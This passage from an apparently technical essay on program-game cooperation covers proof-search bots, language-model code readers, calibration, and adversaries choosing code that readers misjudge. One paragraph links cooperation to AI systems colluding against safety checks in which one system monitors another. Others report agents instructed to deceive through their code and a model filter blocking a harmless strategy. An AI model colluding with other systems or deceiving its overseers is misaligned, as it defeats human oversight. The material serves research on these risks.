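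Another remedy is to choose the thresholds from the reader's record. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes rules that pick the thresholds with the smallest total loss on past cases. A player with a record of the 99%-or-90% reader would see that cooperating at 90% lost points when $b$ was 0.25, and would set its threshold above 90%. It would then earn 2.43, as much as with the calibrated reader. This works only if the record covers similar rivals, and the player has to go back to the record for a new threshold whenever the payoffs change, whereas it could calculate one if the reader's confidence were calibrated.

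### Repeated games and concern for the rival

These thresholds assume one encounter, known payoffs, and a player who cares only about its own average score. Repetition can lower them a lot, because a rival that can't respond to the player's code can still respond to its moves. Suppose that with probability $p$ the rival cooperates until the player defects and then defects forever, and that otherwise it always defects. Neither type reads code, so in a single encounter $a$ equals $b$ and the player should defect however high $p$ is.

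Now let each round lead to another with probability $\delta$. The player can defect throughout, or it can cooperate at first and switch to defecting if the rival defects. Against the first type, cooperating gains $(4\delta - 2)/(1-\delta)$ points over the whole game. Against the second it loses 1 point, in the first round. For $\delta$ above 0.5, cooperating is therefore better if

$$p > \frac{1-\delta}{3\delta - 1}.$$

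When $\delta$ is 0.6, the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average, and $p$ has to exceed 50%. When $\delta$ is 0.9, it lasts ten rounds on average, and about 6% is enough. Even if the payoff for being exploited is −20, the threshold for the longer game is only 57%, because the player suffers that loss once and then stops trusting the rival. A known final round weakens the effect of a longer game. Each player has a reason to defect in that round, so cooperating in the round before can't secure cooperation in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

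Concern for the rival lowers the threshold even in a single encounter. If the player values each of the rival's points at $w$ of its own, cooperating pays if

$$a > \frac{1 - 4w + (4-w)b}{3 - 2w}$$

for any $w$ below 1. With $w$ at 0.25 and $b$ at 0.25, the threshold falls from 67% to 37.5%. With $b$ at 0, any chance of cooperation is enough, because being exploited by a defector now seems no worse than mutual defection. But the same player would still defect against a program that it knew would always cooperate. It would have to value the rival's points at more than two-thirds of its own before it preferred 3 points each to taking all 5.

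## What should a player do when it cannot tell what a rival's program does?

To apply any of the thresholds for cooperating, a player needs an estimate of what the rival will do, and sometimes it has no usable one. The reader may answer "unknown", or a search for a proof may run out of time. The player's program still has to return "C" or "D", so it needs a default.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares the two possible defaults for programs that search for proofs about each other. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its rival will cooperate with it. CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", cooperates unless it finds a proof that its rival will defect. Both stop searching after trying every proof of up to $k$ characters.

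```python
def dupoc(rival_source):
    if proof_exists(k, rival_source, "rival cooperates with dupoc"):
        return "C"
    return "D"

def cupod(rival_source):
    if proof_exists(k, rival_source, "rival defects against cupod"):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

No rival can exploit DupocBot, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. For the same reason, CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it. If $k$ is large enough, two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other and two copies of CupodBot defect, even though CupodBot looks like the friendlier program.

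### Why two copies of DupocBot cooperate

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics what two copies of DupocBot do when they play each other, and around 95% guessed that both defect. The usual reasoning is that the first copy must prove that the second will cooperate, which requires proving that the second can prove that the first will cooperate, and so on without end.

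Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that the regress is not a problem. In its version for proofs of limited length, if the system can prove that a short proof of a statement would make the statement true, then the statement does have a short proof. Here the statement is "both copies cooperate". A short proof of it would make it true, because each copy would find the proof and cooperate. So the proof exists, and the copies find it. Critch and colleagues outline the argument in four steps:

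1. Construct a sentence Ψ that means "if the programs can verify this sentence, they will cooperate".
2. If the programs could verify Ψ, they could also verify that both of them will cooperate.
3. Verifying that would make them cooperate, so Ψ is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of Ψ, so the programs can verify it, and they cooperate.

The same argument, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", shows that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so such a proof exists.

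Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The programs look like mirror images with C and D swapped, but the proof system inside them might treat the two letters differently. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture for a proof system that treats the letters alike. Swapping C and D in a valid proof then gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. Either way, the programs make opposite moves. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because its rival would then be exploiting it. The researchers checked the result, which holds for every $k$, with the proof assistant Lean.

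With the usual payoffs and a large $k$, a choice between the two programs looks like this:

| | Rival submits DupocBot | Rival submits CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| Player submits DupocBot | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Player submits CupodBot | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

DupocBot scores higher against either rival. If both players therefore choose it, each gets 3 points, whereas in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma each gets only 1 when both make the move that is always better.

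DupocBot also does well against a wider range of programs. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcome of every match in a library of eight programs. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot would earn 26 points from one match against each of the eight, including a copy of itself, and CupodBot would earn 15. Two of DupocBot's matches depend on an unsolved question about proof length, and its total would be 22 if they went the other way. When the researchers simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs spread, every population they started with this library ended in full cooperation.

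### What a limited search misses

A search that is too short harms the two programs differently. With $k$ at 10, CupodBot cooperates with a program that always defects, because even the simple proof that this program defects takes more than 10 characters. CupodBot then scores 0. DupocBot with a similarly low limit defects against a program that always cooperates, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out for an equivalent program.

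That second mistake earns DupocBot 5 points instead of 3. A mistaken defection loses it points only against a rival that would have matched its move.

DupocBot may be unable to prove that some cooperative programs will cooperate, however long it searches. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it can prove that its rival is CupodBot. It therefore always cooperates with DupocBot, as a person can see almost at once. But to prove this, DupocBot has to show that CupodTrollBot's search of up to $k$ characters fails, and that proof may be longer than the search limit allows. Whether the proof fits depends on an open problem in logic. If it fits, both programs earn 3. Otherwise, DupocBot earns 5 and CupodTrollBot earns 0.

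Even specialists can misjudge a short program. Critch and colleagues also introduced DIMCID, which defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my rival will defect". They stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on its proof search, it defects against every rival. If DIMCID finds a proof, it defects, so the condition "if I cooperate" is false and the whole statement is true whatever the rival does. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the proof exists.

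### Running the rival's code

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed the simulating program described earlier, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise copies what its rival does against it, so it always cooperates with a copy of itself. Oesterheld compares it to the repeated-game strategy tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

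The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. A program that always defects earns $1 + 4ε$ points against it, or 1.2 points if ε is 5%. Cooperating earns 3 points, so always defecting earns less as long as ε is below 50%.

A rival that defects only occasionally sets a tighter limit. If it cooperates with probability $q$, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability $P = ε + (1-ε)q$, and the rival earns

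$$3qP + (1-q)(1 + 4P).$$

The rival's expected payoff is 3 when $q$ is 1, and any lower $q$ reduces it if ε is at most 1/3. If ε were 40%, a rival that defected 10% of the time would earn slightly more than 3, so cooperation would no longer be stable.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that the program works even against rivals whose code is hard to interpret. However, the program doesn't extend easily to more than two players. With three players, each simulation has to simulate two others, so when ε is 5% it starts an average of 1.9 new simulations, and the total keeps growing.

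### Cooperation with a fallible reader

A player that can neither prove nor simulate what its rival's program will do can ask a language model to read the program and predict its behavior. The model will make mistakes, but players can cooperate despite many of them.

Suppose two conditional cooperators meet, and each cooperates only if its reader approves the other. Each wrongly rejects the other with probability $r$, independently. Both cooperate with probability $(1-r)^2$, each exploits the other with probability $r(1-r)$, and both defect with probability $r^2$. Each player therefore expects

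$$3(1-r)^2 + 5r(1-r) + r^2 = 3 - r - r^2.$$

With $r$ at 10%, that is 2.89. If one player submits a defector instead, and the other's reader wrongly accepts it with probability $f$, the defector expects $1 + 4f$. Cooperating is better as long as

$$f < \frac{2 - r - r^2}{4},$$

which is about 0.47 when $r$ is 10%.

The result changes if both players use the same reader and it misreads either both programs or neither. The players then both cooperate or both defect, and each expects a payoff of $3(1-r) + r = 3 - 2r$.

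| False rejections | Score, separate errors | Limit on *f* | Score, shared errors | Limit on *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 2.89 | 0.47 | 2.80 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 2.61 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.31 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

A reader that rejects half of all cooperators can still support cooperation if it accepts defectors much less often than cooperators. If it rejects 10% of cooperators, it must accept defectors at most about half as often as it accepts cooperators.

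Shared errors do slightly more harm here than separate ones because a mismatch, in which one player exploits the other, gives the pair 5 points in total, while one game of mutual cooperation and one of mutual defection average 4. If the exploited player gets −20 instead of 0, shared errors do far less harm than separate ones. With $r$ at 10%, players whose readers err separately expect 1.09 each, and their cooperation breaks down once $f$ exceeds about 2%. Players whose readers err together expect 2.80 each, because neither ever cooperates while the other defects.

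Shared errors are a realistic possibility. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) observes that interacting agents often already run on the same family of models, and it cites evidence that models from different companies make similar errors. But using the same reader doesn't guarantee shared errors, because the reader judges two different programs. Its mistakes are most likely to coincide when the programs are nearly identical.

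Some of this lost cooperation would not appear as errors in a reader's record. When both players reject each other, both defect, so each reader's prediction of defection is correct. A reader could be perfectly accurate and calibrated about such matches even though both players miss out on 2 points every time.

These limits cover only a switch to open defection, but a player could also keep its conditional cooperator and make it a little stricter. If the player raised its false rejections from 10% to 20% and the rival didn't notice, its score would rise from 2.89 to 3.08, because it would exploit the rival more often. The limit on $f$ also has to hold for every defecting program a rival could submit, not just the average one, because rivals may search for code that the reader misjudges.

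### Choosing a default for "unknown"

A reader that can answer "unknown" leaves part of its error rate up to the player. Suppose it gives these verdicts:

| Verdict | On a conditional cooperator | On an ordinary defector |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooperates" | 70% | 10% |
| "Defects" | 10% | 50% |
| "Unknown" | 20% | 40% |

If both players defect on "unknown", $r$ is 30% and $f$ is 10%. When the players' errors are independent, a cooperator's expected payoff is 2.61 and a defector's is 1.40, so cooperating is better. If both players cooperate on "unknown", $r$ falls to 10% but $f$ rises to 50%. A cooperator's expected payoff is then 2.89 and a defector's is 3.00, so defecting is better.

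A defector can also make its code unreadable on purpose, so that the reader always answers "unknown". It would then earn 5 points from a player that cooperates by default, such as CupodBot, but only 1 from a player that defects by default.

Players can compromise by cooperating on a randomly chosen 40% of "unknown" verdicts, similar to Oesterheld's small chance of cooperating. An unreadable defector then expects 2.60 and an honest cooperator 2.73, so cooperation still holds, and honest players do better than if they always defected on "unknown". In this example, the share could rise to about 43% before unreadable defection became worthwhile.

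### When a program sees only part of its rival

So far, each program has had its rival's full code. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations of caution, a program receives only a belief, which lists the programs its rival might be and gives a probability for each. The program adds up the probabilities of the rivals it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level.

For example, a version of DupocBot might receive a belief that gives 50% to another DupocBot, 30% to a program that always cooperates and 20% to one that always defects. It would cooperate with the first two, which together have a probability of 80%, so it cooperates if its caution level is 70% but not if it is 90%. This version lacks DupocBot's main protection, because at a caution level of 70% it still cooperates when the rival is the defector, and earns nothing.

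More transparency allowed more cooperation, and the change was abrupt. When players had information about how programs behave and a caution level of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the rival's identity, but every simulated population cooperated fully once it removed 48%. Information about the structure of the code gave a similar pattern, though at a caution level of 50% it had to remove only 7% of the uncertainty, half as much as information about behaviour.

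In a related experiment, Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and asked them to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. One of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini, defected at every level. Each result rests on only ten samples. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so a score can encourage a model to cooperate even when it contains no information about the rival.

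Duclaux and colleagues have reason to worry about cooperation, because some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system to check or challenge another, and these methods fail if the two collude. Here, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma represents collusion, and defection represents reporting the other system. Someone designing such a method might therefore want to limit what the systems can learn about each other, whereas players in a program game would want to learn more.

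### The incentive to write readable code

Defecting by default gives rivals a reason to write code that others can understand. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot cooperates only when it can verify that its rival will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative program whose "spaghetti code" it cannot verify.

A player can gain a lot by making its program clearer. In the earlier example, two conditional cooperators reject each other 10% of the time and each expect a score of 2.89. If one player rewrites its program so that the other never misreads it, the first player's expected score rises to 3.20. If both do so, each gets 3.

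Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, makes a similar argument about strategies written in English. One player decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all, and a language model makes that decision by reading both players' strategies and applying the deciding player's. With the payoffs Glass uses, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. A player therefore loses about five times as much when others misread its strategy as when it misjudges theirs, so it gains more by writing clearly than by judging others well.

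In the 2013 open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, each of the 21 entries received its rival's source code, but the top three didn't use it and chose their moves at random. Glass takes this as evidence that attempts to analyse arbitrary programs had failed. Random programs were hard to predict, since one could cooperate when a rival simulated it and then defect in the real game.

But luck also played a part, because each pair met only once. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, the original winner came third on average, and the other two random players came sixth and seventh. The two programs that moved to the top had defected against nearly everyone in the original tournament, so the rerun doesn't show that reading the rival's code helped.

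Language models may be better than the programs of 2013 at reading a rival's strategy. Glass argues that they can recognise a cooperative strategy however its author words it, where a proof search may fail, but that they will sometimes misread one. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78. This agreement shows that the models are consistent, but not that they are accurate, because the model's reading determines the move in Glass's game, whereas the rival's code determines it in a program game.

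A reader can also have its own default. If two strategies each share only if the other would, both sharing and both refusing are consistent with their wording. The models in Glass's study chose sharing. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that the strategy was cooperative and resembled tit for tat. A player who uses a model to judge conditional cooperators relies on this default, which another model might not have.

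Readers can also decline to judge a program for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters blocked eight rounds involving one harmless strategy, so another model had to judge them. A player that defected whenever its reader declined would have defected against that strategy.

### The case against refusing by default

The main drawback of defecting by default is that it loses cooperation with honest programs that happen to be complex. Suppose readers fail to approve 10% of simple conditional cooperators and 60% of complex ones. If these errors are independent, two players with simple programs each have an expected payoff of 2.89, while two with complex programs each have only 2.04, although they are just as willing to cooperate. A program may be complex for a good reason, such as having to handle several kinds of game.

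Defecting by default can also be the wrong choice against the rivals a player actually meets. If 60% of unreadable programs are conditional cooperators that would cooperate with the player and the rest always defect, cooperating with all of them earns 1.8 points on average and defecting earns 1. In a single encounter, cooperating is the better choice if more than one-third of these programs are conditional cooperators.

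However, that share depends on the default. If players are known to cooperate with unreadable programs, defectors have a strong incentive to write them, and the honest share will fall. Cooperating by default therefore makes most sense when authors wrote their programs without expecting it. When rivals can plan around the default, defecting is safer, perhaps with a limited chance of cooperating, as in the 40% example.

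A complex program can still be readable if its author supplies evidence of what it does. DupocBot's simplest search for a proof tries every possible text in alphabetical order, which takes far too long for all but the shortest proofs. Critch and colleagues note that two copies of DupocBot can cooperate in a fraction of a second if the right proof is the first text they try. An author could therefore submit a proof along with a complicated program, and the rival would only have to check it. A written explanation would be easier to produce and might help a language model, but it gives much weaker protection because the explanation could be false.

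## Does calibration hold when the rival chooses the code?

Calibration does not generally hold when a rival chooses the code. It describes a model's average performance over a collection of programs, but a rival submits only one program and can choose one that the model misjudges.

Suppose a player tests its reader on 1,000 programs, half cooperative and half defecting. The reader gives 95% confidence every time and is right on 475 of each half, so it is perfectly calibrated. It wrongly accepts 25 of the 500 defectors, a false acceptance rate of 5%.

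Now suppose a rival that wants to defect has a copy of the reader. It writes 50 defecting programs, asks the copy about each, and submits one that the copy judges cooperative. If the reader has a 5% chance of misjudging each program, independently of the others, the chance that it misjudges at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

If all 500 defectors had searched like this, the reader would have accepted about 462 of them. It would still give its "cooperates" verdicts 95% confidence, but only 475 of those 937 verdicts (51%) would be right.

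In the earlier example where conditional cooperators wrongly reject each other 10% of the time, cooperation breaks down once the false acceptance rate passes 0.47. With a 5% error rate, a rival needs 13 attempts rather than 50 to pass that threshold and make defection worthwhile. The table shows the chance of finding at least one misjudged program.

| Reader's error rate on defectors | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 50 candidates | 200 candidates |
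|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

If a rival can choose from 50 candidate programs, the reader's error rate must be about 0.1% to keep the rival's chance of success to 5%. To establish that rate with 90% confidence, the reader would have to judge about 2,300 defecting programs without a mistake, compared with 45 for an error rate of 5%.

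A well-calibrated reader can also have a very high false acceptance rate. If 95% of the test programs are cooperative, a reader that always answers "cooperates" with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it accepts every defector, so a rival's first attempt to get one accepted would succeed.

### What makes the search harder

The 92% figure depends on the candidates being independent. If they are small variations on one program, the reader will probably judge most of them the same way, and testing 50 may achieve little more than testing one. A rival who learns from each rejection, however, could do better than the formula suggests.

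The figure also assumes that the player's reader repeats the copy's mistakes. Suppose the reader's errors are instead random, with a 5% chance of misjudging any defector on each reading. The reader then has only a 5% chance of misjudging a program that the copy has misjudged. The rival gains only from programs that the reader misjudges consistently, and the rival can find these by asking the copy about each program several times. Requiring ten answers to be unanimous removes most random errors but leaves the consistent ones that the rival can exploit.

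A player can keep its choice of reader private, so the rival has to test its programs on a substitute. If half the programs that get past the substitute also get past the player's reader, the rival's chance of success falls from 92% to about 46%, just under the 47% limit. If the two readers' errors are unrelated, the chance falls to about 5%. Since models from different companies tend to make similar errors, secrecy probably gives only partial protection.

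Deducting points for each attempt also helps. In the same example, an honest conditional cooperator earns 2.89 points on average and a successful defector earns 5. Each attempt has a 5% chance of gaining the difference, so it is worth making only if the deduction is less than about 0.1 points. But if a rival can use the same program against 100 players with the same reader, an attempt is worth making with a deduction of up to about 10 points. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) make a similar point in *Beyond Perturbations* about classifiers in general, that an adversary that finds one error can repeat it.

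The player is better off if the errors are concentrated in a recognisable kind of program. Suppose all 25 accepted defectors are multi-threaded, and multi-threaded programs make up 10% of the collection. The player can then decline to judge multi-threaded programs, which reduces its coverage by 10% and removes every false acceptance it knows about. Honest players with multi-threaded programs are worse off, because the player declines to judge their programs too.

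### Where a statistical guarantee breaks

The abstention rule from Zhou and colleagues first uses calibration programs to choose a threshold. A rival that chooses its program later can't undermine this step, because the step depends only on where the calibration programs come from.

The guarantee requires a new program to come from the same source as the calibration programs. It therefore fails at the next step, when the player applies the threshold to a program that a rival chose because the reader was likely to misjudge it. Zhou and colleagues tested a milder change, a switch between benchmarks, in which nobody had chosen the second benchmark's problems to defeat the rule.

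A general inequality limits the damage. Let $P$ be the source of the calibration programs, $Q$ the source of the programs that the player actually meets, and $R$ the share of programs that the reader misjudges. Then

$$R_Q \le R_P + \text{TV}(P, Q),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. In the example with 1,000 programs, the reader misjudges 5%. If the 500 defectors replace their programs and the cooperators keep theirs, the distance is at most 0.5, so the error rate can't exceed 55%. The search described above raises it to about 49%. If every rival picks a new program, the distance can be 1, and the inequality guarantees nothing.

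### Guarantees that allow for strategy

Some methods account for the rival's response during calibration. They extend conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. When the question is whether a program will cooperate, a set containing only "cooperates" is a verdict, and a set containing both answers means "unknown".

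Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, start from a list of ways an opponent might alter its data. They calibrate on the worst alteration of each example, so the guarantee covers every alteration on the list. For an unlisted alteration, the guarantee weakens by the average total variation distance from the closest listed one. If the alterations involve no randomness, even a slight mismatch can make that distance 1, so they recommend modelling alterations as partly random. They also assume that an alteration never changes the right answer, but a rival in a program game can change what its program does.

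Another approach is to keep recalibrating as rivals adapt, until the reader and the mix of programs stop changing. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* when this can work. Their result depends on a bound, $L$, on how far the mix of programs can shift for a given change in the reader. When $L$ is below 1, the data needed grow by a factor of about $1/(1-L)^2$, which is 4 when $L$ is 0.5 and 100 when $L$ is 0.9. When $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the required coverage in every such environment unless it sometimes returns only "unknown".

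Their proof, translated to a program game, compares two worlds. Rivals cooperate slightly more often than the reader forecasts in the first world, and slightly less often in the second. The data look almost identical for any given forecast, but repeated recalibration ends in nearly universal cooperation in the first world and nearly universal defection in the second. This is a worst case, and a particular game may be easier. In one of their examples, $L$ is inversely proportional to the cost of manipulation, which is another reason to make attempts expensive.

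Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumption about how the adversary chooses its examples, but their method requires a whole batch of them before it can classify any. It looks for an alternative rule that agrees with the classifier on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new examples, then declines to classify those examples. An adversary that repeats one error therefore creates a cluster of examples that the method can detect. A tournament organiser could use this approach, but a player facing a single rival has no batch to examine.

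The method controls errors but sets no fixed limit on how many of the new examples it declines. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) bounds the total loss from errors and abstentions. If an adversary replaces 10% of the examples and each abstention adds 0.2 to the loss, the average loss is at most 0.02 plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. Both results are strongest when the true rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity, an assumption that is hard to justify for the behaviour of arbitrary code.

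### Staying calibrated over many games

A player that meets many rivals can correct its forecasts as it goes. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run against any adversary, even one that knows every past forecast and outcome. Their bound on the total calibration error over $T$ rounds grows like $T^{2/3}$, so the average error per round shrinks towards zero. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowered the exponent to about 0.663.

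The result requires the forecaster to randomise and the rival to choose without seeing the current forecast. Otherwise, the rival could defect whenever the forecast chance of cooperation was above 50% and cooperate whenever it was not, making every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A rival with a copy of a predictable reader could do this by using the copy to work out the forecast. The result also covers only calibration. The forecaster uses past forecasts and outcomes but not the rival's code, so it may be calibrated and still have little idea which rivals will cooperate.

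*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) applies similar ideas to declining to answer. In each round, the method picks a confidence threshold at random, favouring those that have worked well so far. Over many rounds, this brings the error rate among answered questions down to, or close to, a chosen limit, again provided the adversary can't see the current decision.

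The method was tested with GPT-5.4 on 15,000 general-knowledge questions, using agreement among five samples as the model's confidence. A second language model saw the record of past decisions and chose questions to cause as many errors as possible. At first it asked only hard questions, and the method responded by declining more often. The second model then mixed hard questions on which GPT-5.4 was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. The method still kept the error rate below its 20% limit. A player could get the feedback the method requires by watching what each rival does, but a limit on average errors wouldn't protect the player in any single game.

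### Deceptive agents in repeated program games

No published study appears to measure a model's confidence, as opposed to its accuracy, on programs that an opponent chose. Siddiq and colleagues found overconfidence in three model families at six temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output), but nobody had selected the code to mislead the models. SPARC's obfuscated programs, which lowered o4-mini's accuracy only slightly, are not a substitute for an opponent's programs either, because their new names were random.

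Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let agents respond to each other's code. Two agents, both based on the open model Kimi-K2, each wrote a program, and the programs played 10 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents then read each other's code and wrote new programs, until each had written 10. The researchers ran every pairing 10 times. They told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to mislead their opponent when it benefited them, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

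The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to deceptive and purely score-maximising ones. In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma where higher-scoring types spread, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so competition did not reliably eliminate deception.

These results are only weak evidence that deception fails against a reader. The deceptive agents could not test dozens of candidates on a copy of their opponent. Their opponents could also see how each program had behaved, and the agents' programs relied less on reading code after the first match. An agent could therefore misread a program and still recover by responding to its moves, which is not possible in a single encounter.

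### Training on programs written to mislead

In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) train an evaluator model on programs that a generator model writes to defeat it. The generator receives a short Python program and writes a variant that behaves differently on at least one input. It must also supply such an input, which the researchers check by running both programs. The evaluator sees the two programs and wins if it finds any input on which they behave differently.

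Both models began as GPT-4o mini. The researchers trained the generator seven times against a fixed evaluator, then trained the evaluator once. The evaluator's success rate rose from 88.4% to 91.7% on variants of programs that neither model had seen in training, and from 76.0% to 87.0% on variants of the training programs.

The improvement on new programs would only briefly delay a rival that searches through candidates. If the evaluator's errors were consistent and independent, a rival would have needed to try 19 candidates for a 90% chance of success before the training and 27 after it. The generator did not get another turn after the evaluator improved, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if the generator responded. Miceli Barone and colleagues prove that no perfect evaluator can exist, so every evaluator will misjudge some pairs.

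The training carried over only slightly to finding security flaws. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point when the models answered directly and fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points when they reasoned first. Every pair of programs in the game behaved differently, so the results don't show how often the evaluator would see a difference where none exists, the equivalent of a false rejection. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (Poon and Miceli Barone, 2026) added pairs with formal proofs that they behave identically. According to Miceli Barone and colleagues, those proofs account for most of the later study's gain in reasoning ability.

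The evaluator never output a confidence level, so its higher success rate is not evidence of how well calibrated it was. The generator did train on a related task, predicting how often the evaluator would fail on a given pair. A rival that could predict this accurately could choose which programs to try first, and would need fewer tests on a copy of the player's reader.
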